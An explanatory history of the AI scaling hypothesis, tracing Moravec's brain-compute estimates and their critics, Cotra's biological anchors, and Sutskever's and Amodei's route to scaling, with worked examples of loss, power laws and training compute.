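# The scaling hypothesis from Moravec and the Bitter Lesson to Anthropic

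## What is being scaled, and three claims made about it

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that known learning methods, with enough computing power and data, suffice to produce human-level AI. People who reject it think at least one important idea is still missing and that more hardware cannot replace it. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued for an early version in the 1970s. In the late 2010s, a small group of researchers at the AI company OpenAI applied the idea to neural networks, and some of them measured how performance grows with scale. Several of the group left and founded a rival company, Anthropic, in 2021, as Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) recounts. Even a critical work such as *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes scale as the dominant story in AI over the past five years.

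### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long calculation that many simple units carry out in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, combines them and passes on a result. Every connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. The weights make up nearly all of a network's parameters, and a model's size is its number of parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as adjusting these weights in response to the model's mistakes, and nobody writes in rules of grammar or arithmetic.

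One step of training a language model goes roughly like this. The network receives a stretch of text, say "two plus two equals", and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The text shows which token did come next. The training program then works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made that token more probable, and moves the weight a little in that direction. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens.

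The loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually followed, its loss on that token is −log *p*. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, one quarter gives 2 bits, one in 1,024 gives 10 bits, and certainty in the right token gives 0. Researchers average the loss over text kept out of training, so memorising the training text does not help. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, usually cited as Gwern, gives examples of the loss per character. Random guessing has a loss of 8 bits. Knowing how often each letter and space occurs lowers it to about 5, and at around 2 bits the model's sentences start to make sense. People doing the same task reach about 0.7 bits.

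Developers can enlarge the model, the data (the number of tokens it sees) or the compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training). The first two determine the third. For the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues count about six operations per parameter for each training token in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A model with one billion parameters that trains on ten billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, took roughly 5,000 times as many. Enlarging only one of these quantities does little good. Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3 and now runs Anthropic, compared model size, data and training time to the reagents in a chemical reaction, which stops when one of them runs out (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Lex Fridman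 Podcast, 2024).

Pretraining, the first and broadest phase, teaches a model to predict large amounts of text. It occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect the preferences of human raters or come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. The two phases differ in their objective, the quantity that training pushes the model to improve. Prediction has the practical advantage that any text already contains the right answers, whereas somebody has to design the score for RL, as Amodei explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2023 (*Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern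 behind every AI breakthrough*).

In statements from 2020, "scale" refers mostly to pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra compute when models are used. Amodei does not think this change affects the hypothesis. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that Anthropic sees the same steady improvement with scale in RL that it saw in pretraining.

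Models can also learn a task from the text in front of them while their weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Amodei told Patel that around the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, he could supply a list of house prices and floor areas and the model would continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression on numbers it had never seen. Gwern calls this meta-learning, and his essay relies heavily on it because GPT-3 acquired the ability from plain text prediction, without anyone designing it to. In-context learning also complicates a common complaint about sample efficiency, the amount a learner improves per example. Amodei concedes that pretraining uses trillions of tokens, more words than any human encounters. Once trained, though, a model can adapt quickly to material in its context.

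### A power law in numbers

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies the other by a fixed factor. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.8.

| Compute (relative) | Loss (bits per token) | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | |
| 10 | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 1.64 | 0.41 |

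The loss is 4 × C^(−0.097), where C is relative compute. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie on a straight line. Someone with only the first three rows could extend that line to forecast the fifth before using a hundred times more compute. A scaling law is a formula of this kind, fitted to measurements, and it is useful for planning very expensive training runs.

Real curves can be flatter. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5% when neither data nor training time was the limit. They saw no departure from the trend at the top of their range, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

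Optimists and sceptics can both point to such a table. The constant ratio looks like steady progress, but the gain in the last column shrinks while each row takes ten times the resources of the one before, which looks like diminishing returns. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of systems that combine several AI agents, treats the shrinking gains as an inevitable bottleneck. But gains shrink from the first row of any power law, so on their own they do not show that progress is about to stop. Whether they matter depends on what a further drop of 0.4 bits is worth, which the curve does not measure.

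### Predictability, sufficiency and timing

People who say that "scaling works" may mean any of three claims. The predictability claim is that performance improves by a regular, measurable amount as compute, data and model size grow. The sufficiency claim, which is the scaling hypothesis proper, is that scale and known methods together are enough for human-level AI. The timing claim is that human-level AI will arrive by a certain date.

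The claim that scaling is predictable rests on measurement, since there is no accepted theory of why the curves are so smooth. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that the smoothness was almost entirely an empirical fact. The measurements are of the loss, which researchers can sometimes forecast to several significant figures. Particular abilities are much harder to forecast, and Amodei gave the examples of arithmetic and programming, which sometimes appear abruptly. He compared this to the weather, where averages are predictable but a given day is not. Anthropic made the same distinction between overall performance and everything else in a memo summarising its 2022 research.

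So the loss could keep falling exactly as forecast while some human ability failed to appear. Amodei described one way this might happen. Text contains many easy tokens and a few that matter a lot, such as those that determine whether a difficult program works. Because the common tokens dominate average loss, training might improve predictions of those while the signal from the important ones was lost in noise. He thought this unlikely, but a loss curve cannot rule it out. The scaling results did not fully convince him when he first saw them in 2019. He told Patel that he put the chances at about 50 percent at the time.

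Many people accept that scale helps but deny that it is sufficient. The computer scientist John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, took this view in May 1976 in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in processing power that Moravec wanted. But he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would reach human level even with a billion-fold increase, and he suspected that existing computers would be enough if someone programmed them well. Fifty years later, *Position* agrees that scaling is effective but denies that one ever-larger model will be enough. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* holds that scale yields "broader narrow intelligence", meaning systems that cover more tasks but still depend on human design choices. This position is coherent, but it becomes harder to test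 as the list of tasks grows to include most of what people do.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies this as arguably the central disagreement among forecasters, and it also separates the question of whether the scaling laws will hold from the question of whether the results will be enough. Some of the dispute is about what counts as a known method. The paper's optimistic view allows for tool use and gradual improvements to the architecture, so such an optimist and the agent-builders of *Position* may expect rather similar machines. Gwern distinguishes the strong scaling hypothesis, that one simple architecture is enough once it is large, from the weak one, that researchers must first find the right parts and can then enlarge each of them.

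Predicting a date for human-level AI requires further assumptions, chiefly how much compute it needs and how fast compute will grow. The invented table shows how much the growth rate matters, even when the curve and the endpoint stay the same. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) reports that the compute behind the largest models had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it takes four years to get from the top row to the bottom. If compute instead doubled every two years, about the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, it would take around 27 years.

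Moravec revised his dates several times but continued to believe that computing power was the main obstacle. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) thought that electronics could close the gap between computers and brains in a decade. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines of sufficient power in the 2020s. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) lists the successive estimates and attributes the changes to funding that never came and to better calculations of what a brain does. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that exploit computation win in the long run, but gives no date.

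Others have gone from describing the curve to suggesting when human-level AI might arrive. Jared Kaplan, who led the scaling-law work and went on to co-found Anthropic, has given versions of one talk since 2019. Around 2021 it was titled "Scaling Laws, GPT-3, and Self-Supervision"; a later version was titled *Human Level AI by 2030?*. Amodei said in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that simple extrapolation pointed to 2026 or 2027. He also said, though people who quote the first remark tend to omit this, that there were still possible worlds in which it would not happen in 100 years.

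### The statements in order

The table lists the main statements by date. The entries for Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and for Amodei's memo are based on interviews Amodei gave years later.

| Date | Statement | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| May 1976 | Moravec, essay on raw power | Computers are about a million times too weak; a decade could close the gap |
| March 1998 | Moravec, paper on hardware and the brain | Cheap hardware of sufficient power in the 2020s |
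| About 2015 | Sutskever, in conversation with Amodei | Models "just want to learn"; no formula, no date |
| 2017 | Amodei, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" | Compute, data and a few other factors matter far more than clever techniques |
| March 2019 | Sutton, essay | General methods that use computation win in the long run |
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues, scaling laws | Predictability, with formulas for the loss |
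| May 2020 | Gwern, *The Scaling Hypothesis* | Sufficiency, with Moravec's curves as a guide to dates |
| From 2021 | Anthropic, company founded on this outlook | By 2023, all three claims, with the admission that the picture may be wrong |

Going by Amodei's dates, Anthropic's outlook does not seem to descend from Sutton's essay, though the essay is probably the best-known item here. Amodei told Patel that he wrote his memo in 2017 and that Sutton's essay came out "a couple years later" with basically the same hypothesis. He also said that GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, had just come out when he wrote the memo, but OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018. He may have been thinking of results he saw inside the company before the release. Whether he wrote the memo in 2017 or 2018, it came before Sutton's essay, which appeared in March 2019.

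In his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Amodei named Sutskever as possibly the first to hold such views, and mentioned Sutton and Gwern among those who reached similar ones around the same time. The documented influences are several specific links rather than a single line of descent. Sutskever's remark persuaded Amodei that the pattern he had noticed in speech recognition was general. Gwern drew on Moravec's forecasts and OpenAI's published curves. Several members of the scaling-law team co-founded Anthropic.

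## Moravec: computing power sets the pace of machine intelligence

Hans Moravec came to the question of computing power by working on a robot, the Stanford Cart, as a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s. The Cart was a camera on a platform with bicycle wheels. It stood still for 10 to 15 minutes while a computer processed the camera's picture, then rolled forward about a metre and stopped again. This description comes from Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of an April 2026 interview that Moravec gave after many years out of public view. Moravec recalled in 2004 that the laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, was far too slow for even simple stereo vision, and vision is only part of what a brain does. McCarthy, his adviser, thought the field needed a few theoretical breakthroughs rather than faster computers. According to Huxiu, Moravec says this disagreement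 was his main reason for writing for the public.

### Animals, aeroplanes and a factor of a million

Moravec opened his 1976 essay by arguing that intelligence cannot be very hard to build, because evolution produced it more than once. Octopuses and squid have large brains and eyes that form images, though their last common ancestor with us was something like a hydra, with a primitive net of nerves. He described a film in which an octopus pulls the cork out of a sealed fishbowl and eats the lobster inside. Birds split from the human line about 300 million years ago and do their more advanced learning with brain regions that mammals lack. If such different designs all work once they are large enough, size probably matters more than the details.

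He then compared AI research to early aviation. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but early inventors with weak steam engines struggled to get off the ground. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, and engineers refined their wings after they had some experience with bad aeroplanes. He thought AI researchers were working in the reverse order, looking for methods efficient enough to run on their computers, often with no evidence that such methods existed. Faster machines would let them try methods that needed more computation, compare the results and improve on them. In 1976, then, Moravec saw computing power mainly as a way to find good ideas sooner, but he also made the stronger claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known.

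Moravec estimated the shortage of computing power in two ways. For vision, he took the optic nerve's million fibres, assumed that the visual cortex was a thousand simple operations deep, and allowed ten images a second. That makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a whole million-point image. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do one, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. He reduced this to about 100,000 because a program does not have to apply every operation to every part of a picture. His second method counted changes of state. If 40 billion neurons can each fire or stay silent a thousand times a second, the brain produces up to 40 trillion bits a second, against at most ten million or so for the PDP-10. He settled on a round factor of a million.

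Moravec estimated when a machine could match a brain from the price of electronics, which had fallen tenfold every five years. He expected a hundredfold fall in the next five years, because microprocessors were opening a mass market, and a tenfold fall in the five years after that. He estimated that $1,000 in 1976 bought the parts for a machine slightly weaker than the PDP-10. In 1986, a million dollars would therefore buy the equivalent of a million such machines, enough to match a brain.

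### McCarthy's test

McCarthy's written response, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, was short and mostly unfavourable. He doubted that even a billion-fold increase in computing power would be enough, and he called Moravec's statement about known brute-force solutions "simply false". He also denied that animals having neural nets is an argument for using them, on the grounds that evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer can. He allowed that he might have misread Moravec on this point.

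His best objection used Moravec's own estimates. By those estimates, the PDP-10 should be able to process a million-point picture fully, a thousand operations deep, in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model would take 32,000 seconds, about nine hours. So if the brute-force solution to vision was known, Moravec could run it overnight and show everyone the result.

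I find no good answer to this as far as known solutions are concerned.

A shortage of computing power would make a robot that could see slow, but it does not explain why nobody had even a slow one. This objection is weaker against the claim that slow computers hold back research, because someone who waits two days for each result cannot try many ideas. Moravec's later writing relies mostly on this point.

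### The retina as a conversion factor

By 1998 Moravec had a better-known way of measuring the brain. He started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand fairly well what it does and robot vision programs do something similar. The unit is MIPS, millions of instructions per second. The calculation in Moravec's paper has four steps:

1. The retina sends its results down about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. That makes a million detections per image.
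2. It handles about ten images a second, so it makes ten million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

For memory, he allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, which comes to 100 million megabytes.

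The estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec acknowledged that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron. He wanted to estimate the computing power needed for an efficient program that does the same job as a large group of neurons, so he ignored the fine detail of what happens inside each cell.

Moravec checked his figure for the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer uses about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS at chess, one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, and concluded that the match supported the estimate. The support is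 weak, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency and one-thirtieth is the value that makes the two numbers agree.

The history of AI hardware is better evidence. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Early laboratories had some of the largest machines. Later laboratories had less money and more researchers to share it, so they bought cheaper computers of the same speed. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read print, recognise speech and drive across the country. Moravec attributed both AI's long stagnation and its sudden progress to the computing power available to each program.

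### Four forecasts and the price of a graphics card

In his 2004 account, Moravec listed how his expectations had changed since the early 1970s.

| Time of forecast | Power needed (operations per second) | Machine | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | In about 10 years |
| End of the 1970s | Not restated | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | In about 20 years |
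| Mid-1980s, for the book *Mind Children* | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s, for the book *Robot* | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's estimate of the computing power required grew a hundredfold, partly because he first scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and later by volume. He blamed his early missed predictions largely on money, because nobody funded an Apollo programme for AI. But funding cannot be the whole explanation, since the plan in the 1976 essay required only a million dollars. The price he assumed for computing in 1976 must have been much too low, because by the 1998 paper's figures 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990, about what he had thought he could pay for nearly the same power in 1976.

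The hardware forecast was good from the mid-1980s onwards. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, performs about 100 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second. It went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. The card needs a computer around it, and shops have often charged well over the list price, but the forecast's deadline is still several years away. Memory has lagged far behind, as the card has only 32 gigabytes, about one three-thousandth of what Moravec thought a brain holds.

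Moravec forecast human-level machines separately, and that date did slip. In *Interview with Hans Moravec* (November 1998), a questioner pointed out that human-level robots had been forty years away in 1988 and were still forty years away, like fusion power. Moravec advised patience and joked that fusion now seemed only ten years off. His 1998 paper compares human abilities to a landscape that a flood is slowly covering, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He predicted that the water would take another half century to reach the peaks, well after the cheap hardware was due. Huxiu reports that in 2026 he told his interviewer that AI was roughly on track and would not take long.

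### Computing power or knowledge?

The journal that published the 1998 paper also published an exchange about it. In *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computer was supposed to set the pace. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. Hanson also suspected a selection effect in Moravec's examples, which were chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these problems because they seemed to need so much computing, and had instead chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew. Hanson saw no particular reason to expect progress on those problems to follow improvements in hardware.

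Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reproduce intelligence from only the conscious part of thought. He said most thought is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson noticed the concession that knowledge was also needed, and asked whether acquiring it would keep pace with hardware. Moravec granted that something other than computing power would become the limit in extreme cases, such as a sudden gift of enormous computers to a few people. Under the conditions of the time, he still thought computing power was the limit.

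A few days later he offered a simple model. In it, a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The budget is fixed at $200 million a year.

| Researchers | Computing power each, relative to a workstation | Hardware is sufficient in |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | Year 20 |
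| 500 | about 2 | Year 19 |
| 125 | about 8 | Year 17 |
| 10 | about 100 | Year 14 |

Dismissing 99 percent of the researchers saves six years if the remaining ten can make every discovery the thousand would have made. Moravec did not believe they could. He saw AI research as a repeat of evolution by trial and error, in which a lot depends on luck, and ten people get few tries. Hanson answered that the model was incomplete without a function relating successful trials to the number of researchers and the power of their machines. If researchers could work just as well in large numbers, the best plan would be to stop all research, wait for cheap hardware and then hire millions of people at once.

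The model assumes a hardware threshold and leaves open how long the discoveries take, so it does not show that hardware is the only limit. Wlodzislaw Duch, a computational neuroscientist who also commented, made a similar point by citing Japan's fifth-generation computer project, which had promised enormous numbers of logical inferences per second but achieved little.

Language models blur Hanson's distinction between knowledge and compute. They acquire much of their knowledge during pretraining, so what looked like a shortage of knowledge turned out to be partly a shortage of compute. This supports Moravec's argument, but his argument doesn't account for the fact that pretraining works only because people had already written an enormous amount of text and put it where developers could collect it.

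### Is the brain a useful yardstick?

The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was representative of the rest of the brain. The retina is highly optimised and nearly flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do far more computing. In his comments in the exchange with Hanson, Sandberg made his own estimate. He divided the cortex into about 100 million columns of neurons and assumed that each column connects to one percent of the others and that every connection carries 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

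Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for it. He did not know whether the retina was unusually dense with computation, because vision matters so much, or unusually sparse, because it has to be thin and transparent. If computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold error in either direction moves the date when the hardware arrives by only about seven years. Sandberg's last question, "How much do algorithms matter?", was harder, and Moravec did not answer it directly.

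Running a mind is also different from producing one. Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second is the power of a working adult brain, which adds up to roughly 10²³ operations over 30 years (about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds). OpenAI put the training of GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. That is 3.1 × 10²³ operations, about three times what a brain would use in 30 years by Moravec's estimate, yet GPT-3 was far below human level.

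A computer with the power Moravec assigned to a brain would take about 100 years to train GPT-3 but, with enough memory, could run the finished model at nearly 300 tokens a second. Moravec came close to recognizing this gap between training and running a model. In his 1998 paper, he predicted that big computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, would learn from large training sets, and that the makers would copy the result into every robot they sold. A computer of that size would train GPT-3 in about 36 days. But Moravec based his dates on the price of the robot's computer and did not add the cost of the factory's.

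### Cotra's anchors and Yudkowsky's attack

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI. Her report, known as "biological anchors", uses several guesses taken from biology, including one based on a network about the size of the brain and another based on all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution. She then estimated when somebody would be able to afford that much compute, given falling prices, rising budgets and better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

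Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 essay in which he argues with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He wrote that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Only the first can be charted reliably. The brain is evidence of how much computing power evolution needed, he argued, but evolution used methods quite unlike ours. The brain also runs on about 20 watts of electricity, and nobody would forecast AI for the year in which a computer could draw 20 watts.

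His view has some historical support. He reads *Mind Children* as predicting strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations a second. Several had passed that speed by the early 2000s, according to Moravec's own 2004 account, but strong AI did not arrive with them.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that Cotra's figures are better understood as a loose upper limit. Once a brute-force route to AI becomes affordable, someone will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. He also defended Moravec's forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* calls the forecast impressive, given that most people in 1988 would have said human-level AI was nowhere in sight. Karnofsky was praising it only relative to those views, since his own median for transformative AI was about 2060, at least forty years after Moravec's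 dates. He added that the forecast looks even better on Yudkowsky's shorter timelines.

Later evidence has contradicted parts of both positions. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, finds that Cotra was nearly right about spending and chip prices but badly wrong about algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that gives the same performance for less compute. She assumed about 30 percent a year, and the later estimate is 200 percent. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, whereas her model and a 2023 successor projected about 3.6-fold. With the newer numbers, the successor model gives a date of 2030.

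Yudkowsky guessed that the exact GPT design, scaled to the size of a brain, would level off at about what one would expect of GPT-4. Developers have since built models well beyond GPT-4, but they added a good deal of reinforcement learning, so his guess has not been tested exactly. The new paradigm he thought likely had not appeared when the review came out. His broader conclusion that 2050 was too late looks much more accurate.

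The 200 percent figure matters most for Moravec's forecast. If methods improve threefold every year, the amount of hardware needed for a given ability falls faster than the price of hardware, so a forecast based only on chip prices leaves out the larger factor. Moravec expected faster machines to lead to better programs, but he never gave a rate for that improvement.

### Data, neural networks and the road to Anthropic

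Moravec knew that learning would matter more as programs grew. His 1998 paper describes Sphinx II, a Carnegie Mellon speech recogniser that learned from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers. He also noted that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, while the brain has 100 billion neurons, so experience must shape much of the brain. But he never estimated how many examples a human-level machine would need. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would run the necessary experiments and gather the data.

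Moravec also did not expect neural networks to be the route to machine intelligence. In the 1998 exchange with Hanson and the others, he said that designs more specialised for their situation seemed "much superior for robots". He argued that fast computers, unlike the brain, do not have to make do with very slow components. Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec, like most of his colleagues, did not take them seriously. Huxiu quotes him as still astonished in 2026 that Hinton's ideas led to machines that pass the Turing test. Those ideas had looked to him like a cargo cult, a copy of a structure that nobody understood. He had expected engineers to write an advanced AI in modules and decide its motives in detail, and he now doubts that people can control systems that grow out of data.

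So Moravec thought computing power was the bottleneck, but he did not hold the scaling hypothesis in its present form, that a known learning method needs only compute and data. Gwern, who praises Moravec lavishly, combined the two ideas in 2020.

There is little documented connection between Moravec and Anthropic's founders. What there is runs through the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose charts of exponential progress owe a great deal to Moravec, according to Huxiu. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) observed, in a review he first wrote in 2005, that Kurzweil's case for human-level AI depended heavily on Moore's law. Amodei told Patel that by 2005 he had read Kurzweil and some of Yudkowsky's early writing, but that it all looked far away and the AI of the day did not seem to work. He changed his mind about whether AI worked after AlexNet, a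 neural network that did unusually well at recognising images in 2012, and he dates his views on scaling to experiments he began two years later.

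## Sutskever: "the models just want to learn"

Amodei ran those experiments at the Chinese company Baidu, where his job was to build the best speech recogniser he could. He had plenty of recordings and GPUs (graphics chips that do many calculations at once). As he added layers, trained for longer and put in more data, the results improved in a regular way. He assumed this was peculiar to speech. Then, shortly before OpenAI started in December 2015, he met Ilya Sutskever. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that one of the first things Sutskever said to him was "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei compared the remark to a Zen koan. It convinced him that the pattern he had seen was general, and he later found it in OpenAI's work on the video game Dota and in robotics. He thought robotics, which many people took as a counterexample, only lacked data.

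The wording therefore depends on Amodei's memory of a conversation about eight years earlier, and the conditions that usually accompany it (good data, a big enough network, no numerical trouble) are Amodei's explanation. Sutskever did express the same view in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, where he told Beyer that if you train a very large and deep network on a lot of data, "you will almost necessarily succeed". He was less certain in private. In a March 2023 interview with Patel, he said that in 2015 he had wanted to make the biggest possible bet on deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, without knowing how far it would go. He made aggressive predictions at the time but believed them perhaps 50 percent.

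### What "want" stands for

By "the models just want to learn," Sutskever meant that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights to lower the loss, works far more reliably than people expected. When he began his doctorate, researchers commonly trained deep networks one layer at a time, because training all the layers together tended to get stuck.

There were two main reasons for this. First, the program works out how a weight in the first layer affects the loss by multiplying together roughly one factor for each layer above. If every factor is 0.5, ten layers shrink the signal to about a thousandth, and the first layer hardly changes. If every factor is 1.5, the signal grows 58-fold and the weights jump about. Second, the loss can be very steep in one direction and almost flat in another, so a step small enough to be safe in the steep direction makes almost no progress in the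 flat one. Mathematicians call this bad conditioning, and it is one of the obstacles Amodei had in mind.

James Martens, a fellow student at Toronto, found a way round these problems in 2010. His "Hessian-free" optimizer estimates the curvature of the loss and takes longer steps where the loss is flat. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a 2020 interview, Sutskever told Fridman that he realised how powerful deep networks were when he saw that Martens could train one with all its layers together. In 2013, Sutskever, Martens and two colleagues showed that ordinary gradient descent could do about as well if it had carefully chosen starting weights and used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

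Sutskever also argued that good solutions must exist. A person can recognise an object in about a tenth of a second. Neurons are slow enough that each can fire only about ten times in that period, so the brain must finish the task in about ten successive steps, however many neurons work in parallel. A ten-layer network also takes ten steps, so if it is wide enough, some setting of its weights should perform the same task. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* reports that Sutskever and a fellow speaker expected large ten-layer networks to match people at any perception task that takes a person 0.1 seconds. Moravec had used the brain to estimate how much hardware a machine needs, whereas Sutskever used it to argue that a known type of network was already deep enough.

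The argument assumes that an artificial unit can stand in for a neuron. It also leaves open whether training will find the right weights, even if they exist. Both speakers admitted that the excitement about training rested on experience, with little theory behind it. Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015* discusses an interview in which Sutskever said that a simple algorithm can find the best network if the dataset is large. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best network, but in practice it kept finding networks that were good enough.

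University of Toronto course slides quote "Success is guaranteed", a slogan Sutskever used in a 2014 talk, and say this requires a large enough network and a large enough set of labelled examples. With too few examples, a big network memorises them and does badly on anything new. The slides note that people seem to need very few labels. Children, for example, have to learn most words without anyone pointing at what they mean.

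### Images and translation

By the time he met Amodei, Sutskever had two impressive results behind him. The first was AlexNet, which he built in 2012 with Alex Krizhevsky and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton. It sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Five layers detected patterns in small patches of the image, and three more combined the results. The network had about 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in a collection called ImageNet. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

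Training took five to six days on two gaming GPUs. At the cards' top speed of about 1.6 trillion operations a second each, the run used at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 1/200,000 of the compute used to train GPT-3. Together, the two cards had about 3 percent of the computing power that Moravec estimated for a brain. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" says that its results should improve simply with faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

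AlexNet needed some new techniques as well. A simpler rule for computing each unit's output made training several times faster, and randomly switching off units during training reduced memorisation. Both techniques fit Amodei's description of clearing obstacles out of the way, since neither put knowledge about photographs into the network. Sutskever told Patel that the work was "a new understanding of very old things".

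Two years later Sutskever and two colleagues at Google applied a similar approach to translation. Their system used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sequence one word at a time and keep a running record of it. One LSTM turned an English sentence into 8,000 numbers, and a second wrote a French sentence from those numbers, without either being given any rules of grammar. The researchers scored the output with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale up to 100. *Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2014) reports a score of 34.81 for five such systems working together, each with 384 million parameters. A conventional system that translated phrase by phrase scored 33.30. The LSTMs scored higher even though their vocabulary was limited to 80,000 French words and they lost points whenever the human translation used any other.

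The details of this result weaken the case for scale alone. A single LSTM system scored about 30.6, below the conventional system, and the researchers won only by combining five. Even the 30.6 depended on feeding in the words of each English sentence in reverse order, which put the first English words close to the first French words and made the connection between them easier to learn. Without the reversal, a single system scored about 26. The reversal required no extra compute, and the gain from it was about three times the final margin of victory.

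Both results, from two quite different fields, show that large networks could beat systems that experts had designed by hand. Each compares one kind of system with another, so neither shows how performance grows with size. Amodei came closer to measuring that with his adjustments at Baidu.

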